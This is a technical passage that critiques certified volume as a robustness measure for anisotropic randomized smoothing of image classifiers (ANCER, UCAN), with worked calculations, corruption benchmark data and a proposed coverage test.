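The idea of maximizing certified volume came from research on networks without added noise. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) certified boxes, in which each pixel i may change by up to its own limit ε_i. The method calculates how far the limits allow the network's class scores to move. It then searches for the limits with the largest product that keep the correct class's lowest possible score above every other class's highest possible score. If the final limits break this condition, the method shrinks them all by 1% at a time until they satisfy it.

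The next table compares the best equal limits with the geometric mean of the unequal ones, for pixel values from −1 to 1. The MNIST rows are for a network with three layers of 300 neurons, and the other rows are for one with three layers of 1,024.

| Dataset | Training | Equal limits | Unequal limits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
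| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The last ratio corresponds to a volume about 10²²⁰⁰ times as large. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger volume doesn't guarantee a larger limit for every pixel, because the search can tighten some limits to loosen others. The geometric means don't show how much the tightest limit shrank.

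Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, also let the limits differ between brightening and darkening a pixel. For a one-dimensional input at 0.3, with a lowest valid value of 0 and a class change at 0.5, a symmetric interval can cover only 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric one can cover 0 to 0.5. Gaussian smoothing cannot produce such an asymmetric region, because its ellipsoid is always centred on the input. On one Fashion-MNIST network, the geometric mean of the limits was 1.41 times that of equal limits. Li and colleagues convert this into 1.41⁷⁸⁴ times the volume, about 10¹¹⁷, and call it a "great performance gain". The same 41% increase on ImageNet would multiply the volume by more than 10²²⁰⁰⁰.

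One argument for volume is that a certified region always lies inside the network's true safe region, so a larger one approximates it more closely. This is reasonable for a fixed network, whose true safe region does not depend on which box the method tries. It does not carry over to smoothing, because changing the noise changes the smoothed classifier and its safe region. For the same reason, it is sound to choose a separate box for each image, but not separate noise.

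The two papers disagree about whether the best shape varies between images. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the limits for different MNIST images, and 0.996 after adversarial training, where 1 means that the limits have the same proportions. Li and colleagues object that this measure depends mostly on the largest limits, while the important pixels have the smallest ones. For an adversarially trained convolutional network, the cosine similarity was still 0.92, although the shapes looked very different. The Wasserstein distance, which is sensitive to where the limits are large or small, was greater on average between these shapes than between images of different digits. Volume has a similar weakness to cosine similarity because it is insensitive to a few very short axes.

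### What volume leaves out

An attacker needs only one weak direction, but the proxy radius barely changes when a region has one. Suppose a certified region for a CIFAR-10 image starts as a ball, and one of its 3,072 axes shrinks to a tenth of its length. The radius of the inscribed ball falls by 90%, while the proxy radius falls by less than 0.1%. Making the other axes 0.1% longer would more than restore the proxy radius.

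In the flat-boundary example, by contrast, the certified volume can grow without limit while the distance to the boundary stays 1. With 3,072 coordinates and noise of standard deviation s along every axis but the first, the volume is proportional to s to the power 3,071.

The extra volume in this example is safe because the classifier ignores every direction but the first. But it doesn't show a gain in robustness, since the same classifier can have any certified volume at least as large as the isotropic ball's.

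### The length tolerated in a typical direction

Volume might still be a good guide to random perturbations, as opposed to the worst ones. To check this, pick a direction u of length 1 and move away from the input until the certified region ends. The distance is

r / √(u_1²/σ_1² + … + u_n²/σ_n²).

In a random direction, each u_i² averages 1/n. With thousands of coordinates, the sum is usually close to its average, so the length tolerated in a typical direction is about

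r / √((1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_n²)/n).

The typical length never exceeds the proxy radius, because the arithmetic mean of the 1/σ_i² is at least as large as their geometric mean, which is 1 divided by the square of the geometric mean of the σ_i. The two lengths are equal only for isotropic noise. The typical length is also at least as large as the inscribed ball's radius.

Suppose half the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image have noise with σ = 0.25 and the other half σ = 1.25. The ratio between the two σ values, 5, is the highest that Eiras and colleagues report for ANCER. The table compares this noise with isotropic noise of σ = 0.4, assuming both give the same gap r. Equal gaps are plausible only if the network largely ignores the noisier pixels.

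| Noise | Worst direction | Typical direction | Proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 on half the pixels, 1.25 on the rest | 0.25r | 0.35r | 0.56r |
| σ = 0.4 on every pixel | 0.40r | 0.40r | 0.40r |

The ellipsoid has more than 10⁴⁴⁶ times the volume of the ball, but it certifies smaller perturbations in both the worst direction and a typical one. In nearly all random directions, it extends between 0.33r and 0.36r from its center.

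This happens because volume weights directions very unequally. The ellipsoid's volume equals the unit ball's volume times the average, over all directions, of the nth power of the tolerated length. A direction in which the region extends twice as far therefore counts about 10⁹²⁵ times as much. Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies about 0.9r from the input, at points where the noisier pixels account for 96% of the squared change. Those pixels have a share that large in fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ random directions.

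A large certified volume is useful if the perturbations of interest fall mainly on the pixels with strong noise. It is a poor measure of robustness to perturbations in arbitrary directions.

### How far the superset condition helps

Supporters of volume can reply that the superset condition rules out this kind of trade. The ellipsoid in the table does not contain the ball of radius 0.4r, so it would not be superior under Eiras and colleagues' definition, whatever its volume.

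ANCER's relaxed objective, the proxy radius plus κ times the inscribed ball's radius, enforces this condition only approximately. If the search does not end with a lower value than it started with, then

inscribed radius ≥ R_iso − (proxy radius − R_iso)/κ.

The inscribed ball's radius can therefore shrink by at most 1/κ times the gain in proxy radius. With the default κ of 2 and a 59% gain in proxy radius, the ball's radius could shrink by up to 29%. With the κ of 0.000001 that Labarbarie and colleagues used, this limit is too loose to be useful.

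In the worked case, κ determines whether ANCER would select the ellipsoid or the ball. With κ = 2, the objective is 1.06r for the ellipsoid and 1.20r for the ball, so ANCER would select the ball. With κ = 1, the objective is 0.81r for the ellipsoid and 0.80r for the ball, so it would select the ellipsoid. The paper's code listing accepts κ as an argument but never uses it, which is equivalent to setting κ = 1.

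The floor on each σ_i doesn't rule out the trade either. Starting from σ = 0.4 everywhere, the search could keep σ_i at 0.4 for half the pixels and raise it to 2 for the rest. If the gap then fell by 37.5%, the result would be the ellipsoid in the table.

In practice, ANCER mostly avoided such trades, since its inscribed ball was usually at least as large as the isotropic balls. The length tolerated in a typical direction always lies between the inscribed radius and the proxy radius, so the published averages of those radii bound its average. For Gaussian noise and networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, this average length was between 30% and 59% above the best isotropic radius on CIFAR-10, and between 47% and 61% above it on ImageNet. These gains hold on either measure, provided that the noise stays frozen. For uniform noise on ImageNet, with lengths in the L1 norm, the bounds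 allow anything from almost no gain to more than a doubling.

UCAN has no superset condition. The inscribed radii that Hong and colleagues report probably come from different models than the ones trained for volume, so they cannot provide the lower limit for those models.

### Certified accuracy at a proxy radius

Eiras and colleagues define certified accuracy at a given proxy radius as the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a region of at least that volume. Hong and colleagues' formula for the same quantity is different. It requires the prediction to stay correct for every δ with

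‖δ‖ ≤ R · (σ_1σ_2⋯σ_n)^(1/n),

where R is their symbol for the gap when the unscaled noise has standard deviation 1. This would make the whole ball with the ellipsoid's volume safe, which the theorem does not prove.

In the worked case, that ball has radius 0.56r. A random point in it is almost certainly close to its surface, in a direction where the ellipsoid extends only to about 0.35r. The chance that the point lies inside the ellipsoid is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰, so the two regions barely overlap even though they have the same volume.

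The error affects the definition but not the reported numbers, because UCAN's algorithm computes the proxy radius from the vote and the σ_i without testing any ball. Elsewhere, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is "not developed to bound the perturbation". They also say that it subsumes the certified radius because it is never smaller. This reasoning fails for a guarantee, because a larger number is better only if the theorem supports it.

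The paper's summary of results mixes the two measures. It reports improvements over the best earlier method of 142.5% on MNIST, 182.6% on CIFAR-10 and 121.1% on ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are for the inscribed ball, but the ImageNet figure is for the proxy radius. Measured by the inscribed ball, the ImageNet improvement is 100%.

### Volume outside the range of valid images

A certified ellipsoid may include points that are not valid images, because pixel brightness only runs from 0 to 1. Pfrommer and colleagues exclude these points from their volumes, but the proxy radius includes them.

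With r = 2 and σ = 1, each semi-axis of the region is twice the full brightness range. But at a typical point in the region, the change is spread over all 3,072 coordinates, so each one changes by only about 2/√3072, or 9 of the 255 brightness levels. Nearly all of the region around a mid-grey image therefore consists of valid images.

Black and white pixels reduce the valid volume more. An ellipsoid aligned with the pixel axes is symmetric in each pixel, so any given pixel is darker than in the original image in half the ellipsoid's volume. If the pixel is already black, that half is invalid. If 600 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, at most 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 10⁻¹⁸¹, consists of valid images. Counting only this volume reduces the proxy radius by at least 41%. For such an image, the proxy radii of about 6 that Hong and colleagues report for UCAN's fixed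 noise on MNIST would fall to 3.5 or less.

A ball around the same image loses at least the same fraction of its volume, so completely black or white pixels do not by themselves favour either shape. Pixels close to the limits can favour the ellipsoid unfairly. For example, if the noise on a CIFAR-10 pixel with a brightness of 0.02 becomes five times as strong while r stays the same, the pixel's typical change within the region rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The formula multiplies the volume by 5, but the invalid share rises from about 2% to 34%, so the volume of valid images grows only about 3.4 times.

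The cube of all valid images has a volume of 1, the same as a ball of radius 6.8 on MNIST or 13.4 on CIFAR-10. A certified region with a larger proxy radius must include invalid images. In the flat-boundary example, the proxy radius passes 13.4 when s is about 13.5 and keeps growing, even though the part of the region that an attacker could use cannot be larger than the cube.

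## Whether certified ellipsoids contain realistic perturbations

An ellipsoid's extra volume is useful if it contains changes that a camera, a compression program or an attacker would make. Eiras and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it does. The first is the altered CIFAR-10 images that only the ellipsoid covers. The second is ANCER's noise maps, which usually put the most noise on the background, so the ellipsoid extends furthest there.

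The altered images are weak evidence, since any ellipsoid that extends beyond the ball contains similar examples. Most points in a certified region look like the original image because a short perturbation spread over thousands of values barely alters each value. Eiras and colleagues do not explain how they chose their examples, so it is unclear whether such changes would occur in practice.

### Changes to the background

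If a perturbation affects only pixels whose noise has standard deviation s, the ellipsoid contains it up to length r·s, which is s/σ_min times the radius of the inscribed ball. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, s/σ_min was as high as 5 and the inscribed radius averaged 0.871.

Suppose an image has that ratio and that radius, and someone tints an 8 × 8 patch of high-noise background, which contains 192 values. The inscribed ball allows each value to change by 16 brightness levels, which produces a faint tint. The ellipsoid allows 80, which produces a clearly visible square, so the gain is real for small background edits.

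Larger backgrounds gain much less. If most pixels had five times the minimum noise, the proxy radius would be far above the inscribed radius, but the published averages are close together. For an even change to k of the n values, the gain over the inscribed ball is at most

(proxy radius / inscribed radius)^(n/k).

This holds because the ellipsoid contains an even change only up to r times the geometric mean of the σ_i on the changed pixels, and every σ_i is at least σ_min. The table gives the limit for an image whose two radii have the same ratio as the published averages.

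| Networks | Whole image | Half the image | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training of Cohen and colleagues | 22% | 50% | 124% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at σ = 1 | 14% | 30% | 68% |
| ImageNet, training of Cohen and colleagues | 9% | 20% | 43% |

The gains over the best isotropic ball are larger because ANCER's inscribed ball was larger than that ball. With Cohen and colleagues' training, a uniform change to half of an image could reach 14 levels instead of 7 on CIFAR-10, and 2 instead of 1 on ImageNet. A different wall or sky behind the object would change the image far more.

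### A uniform change in brightness

When the light changes, nearly every pixel changes with it. If every value rises by c, the perturbation is inside the ellipsoid when

c · √(1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_n²) < r.

The largest allowed c is the length tolerated in a typical direction divided by √n, so it cannot exceed the proxy radius divided by √n. At ANCER's average proxy radius, this limit is 1.772/√3072 = 0.032 on CIFAR-10, or about 8 brightness levels, and 1.981/√150528 = 0.0051 on ImageNet, or 1.3 levels. The best isotropic ball allows about 5 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet.

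These averages count misclassified images as zero. Leaving those images out raises ANCER's limits to roughly 9 levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, which is still hardly noticeable.

More noise would not solve the problem, because the L2 norm of a brightness shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, but the gap does not. On ImageNet, a shift of a tenth of the brightness range has an L2 norm of 39. With 100,000 draws, the gap cannot exceed 3.8, so the geometric mean of the σ_i would have to be at least 10, which is ten times the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much independent noise.

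The limit applies to ellipsoids whose axes line up with the pixels. Brightness noise shared by all pixels, as in *TSS*, avoids it. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gap of 1.28, this noise certifies a brightness shift of about 33 levels at any resolution.

### Blur, fog and movement

Other common changes also have large L2 norms. CIFAR-10-C, a standard benchmark, contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) gives the average L2 distance between the clean and corrupted images for all 75 combinations. The table shows nine of the corruptions.

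| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Pixelation | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 |

Seven of the 75 averages are no larger than ANCER's average proxy radius of 1.77: three levels of defocus blur, two of pixelation, and the mildest levels of JPEG compression and shot noise. Only the two mildest levels of defocus blur are below 1.117, the average radius of the best isotropic ball. Ellipsoids may therefore cover some mild blur and compression that a ball does not, but they are too small to cover most weather and lighting effects.

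Comparing average lengths is only a rough guide, since an ellipsoid extends beyond its proxy radius in some directions. A corruption longer than that radius could still lie inside the ellipsoid if it mostly affected high-noise pixels. This is unlikely for fog, which covers the whole picture. It also seems unlikely for blur, which mainly alters edges, including the object's outline, where ANCER's noise maps suggest the ellipsoid is relatively narrow.

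Shifts and rotations also move edges. Suppose a straight vertical edge crosses a CIFAR-10 image, with brightness 0.3 on one side and 0.7 on the other. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by 0.4 each, for an L2 norm of 3.9. The same shift in an ImageNet image has a norm of 10.4. Shifting one edge by one pixel thus already exceeds ANCER's average proxy radius, and a photograph has many edges. Adding noise to the parameters of the movement handles such changes better. *GSmooth*, which certifies transformations such as blur and rotation, was always more accurate under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 than its certificates guaranteed.

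L2 length is also a poor measure of how serious a change is. Elastic distortion has a smaller L2 length at higher severity, and fog lowers accuracy much more than a brightness change of similar length. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security measure, notes that such distances may not reflect how hard a geometric change is to make or detect. It also warns that many certificates are too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls common corruptions safe because they preserve the true label even when their norms are large.

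A classifier can still label an image correctly after a change that falls outside the certified region. In the 2021 experiments, adversarial training against perturbations of L2 norm 0.1 gave 83.4% average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, although most of its corruptions have norms more than 20 times as large. The same training reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. Certificates and accuracy on corrupted images therefore have to be measured separately.

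### Smoothed classifiers on corrupted images

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested isotropic smoothing on corrupted images and sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency. Low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, change the image gradually across large areas. High-frequency ones, such as noise and pixelation, change it from one pixel to the next. Blur and elastic distortion are in between. The table shows the average certified radius for networks trained with Gaussian noise.

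| Dataset | σ | Clean | High frequency | Middle | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |

For low-frequency corruptions, the certified radius fell by 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 74% on ImageNet. Networks trained for accuracy on corrupted images still classified the corrupted CIFAR-10 images well, so those images were not simply too hard. The radii describe balls around the corrupted images, so they do not show whether the ball around a clean image contains its corrupted copy. They suggest that the certified radius on clean images is a poor predictor of how a smoothed classifier handles bad weather.

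Sun and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding a single-frequency wave with L2 norm 4 to each CIFAR-10 test image. The average certified radius was below 0.3 for all low and middle frequencies but high for the highest ones. They attribute this to training with Gaussian noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. Photographs have very little high-frequency content, so the noise mostly trains the network to ignore high frequencies.

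Training for larger certified balls does not necessarily help with corruptions. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training of smoothed classifiers did not improve mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over plain Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.460 by varying the frequency content of the training images and rewarding consistent predictions. Most of the gain came from the consistency term, which alone raised the radius to 0.439.

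They changed the training images but kept the smoothing noise isotropic. Noise that is stronger at low frequencies would produce an ellipsoid with its longest axes along gradual changes, such as shifts in brightness. This noise would need only one variance per frequency instead of a full covariance matrix, and the ellipsoid could have the same shape for every image. It is unclear how much low-frequency noise a classifier can tolerate, because low frequencies also carry most of the image content.

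*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) comes closer to measuring coverage. It trains a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic corruption of a given image, then adds the smoothing noise to those numbers instead of the pixels. A ball of radius 10.2 in this space contains 75% of the CIFAR-10 corruptions. The strongest noise could certify that radius only if the classifier made the same prediction on all 10,000 noisy samples, which happened for no test image. The noise vectors averaged about 23 in length, so the classifier had to handle changes more than twice as large as the radius to be certified.

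### Ellipsoids fitted to natural variation

Niazi and colleagues tested their noise on 100 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, using a network that detects smiles. The noise copies the variation among an image's 500 nearest training examples. The table shows the share of images classified correctly with any positive radius.

| Noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
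| Isotropic, same σ | 72% | 45% | 45% |
| Isotropic, same overall strength | 92% | 80% | 47% |
| Equal in the neighbours' directions only | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Proportional to the neighbours' variation | 92% | 91% | 86% |

The first row is not a fair comparison, because at the same σ the isotropic noise vectors are more than six times as long. The 45% is what a classifier gets by always answering "no smile". The other three rows use noise of equal overall strength. Most of the remaining gain at σ = 1 came from restricting the noise to the directions in which the neighbours vary. Matching the amount of variation in each direction added only four percentage points.

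Niazi and colleagues illustrate the method with noisy copies of faces with different smiles, mouths, skin tones and hair. These pictures do not represent the certified region, because smoothing noise is much longer than certified perturbations, as Cohen and colleagues pointed out for isotropic noise. Measured in units of the neighbours' standard deviation in each direction, the average certified radius at σ = 1 was 1.157, while a typical noise vector has length √499, or about 22. The pictures therefore lie roughly 19 times as far from the original image as the edge of the certified region.

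Real differences between faces also fall far outside the certified ellipsoid. In the same units, the difference between any two of the 500 neighbours has length √998, or about 32, if the neighbours vary in 499 independent directions. The certificate therefore covers only the first 4% of the change from one neighbour to another. Niazi and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per certificate, which limits the radius to 1.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be 3.8, or 12% of the change.

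The method looks better for a change along a single direction. If one direction corresponds to lighting, for example, the certificate covers a change of 1.157 standard deviations, which could be much more than a ball covers. But this guarantee, like UCAN's, holds only if the noise shape stays the same when the image changes.

Larger regions of this kind would not always be better. A smile detector should change its answer when the smile changes, and the variation among neighbours includes changes in smile. An ellipsoid large enough to contain those changes would certify a wrong answer for some of them. Any method that learns the ellipsoid's shape from natural variation has to separate the changes that preserve the label from those that do not.

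### A direct test of coverage

No published study appears to have measured what share of realistic perturbations lies inside certified ellipsoids. Eiras and colleagues report no attacks and no tests on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C would make the measurement easy, because every corrupted image has a clean original.

1. Certify each clean test image with ANCER and with the best isotropic σ, and save the σ_i and the gap r.
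2. Subtract the clean image from each of its 75 corrupted copies to get δ.
3. Check whether √(δ_1²/σ_1² + … + δ_n²/σ_n²) is below r, and whether ‖δ‖ is below the isotropic radius.
4. Report the share inside each region for every corruption and severity.
5. Repeat step 3 after randomly reassigning the σ_i to different pixels.

The last step separates the effect of the ellipsoid's shape from that of its size by shuffling the σ_i while keeping r fixed. This leaves the volume and inscribed ball unchanged. The shuffled ellipsoid is not a valid certificate, but it can serve as a control. If it contains as many corruptions as the original, ANCER's shape has no special connection with realistic changes. The same test would work for background replacements, small shifts and consecutive video frames.

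With frozen noise, attacks just outside the ellipsoid would show how much of the true safe region the certificate misses. With recomputed noise, as in the deployed system, the most damaging result would be a successful attack that uses a realistic change inside the ellipsoid.
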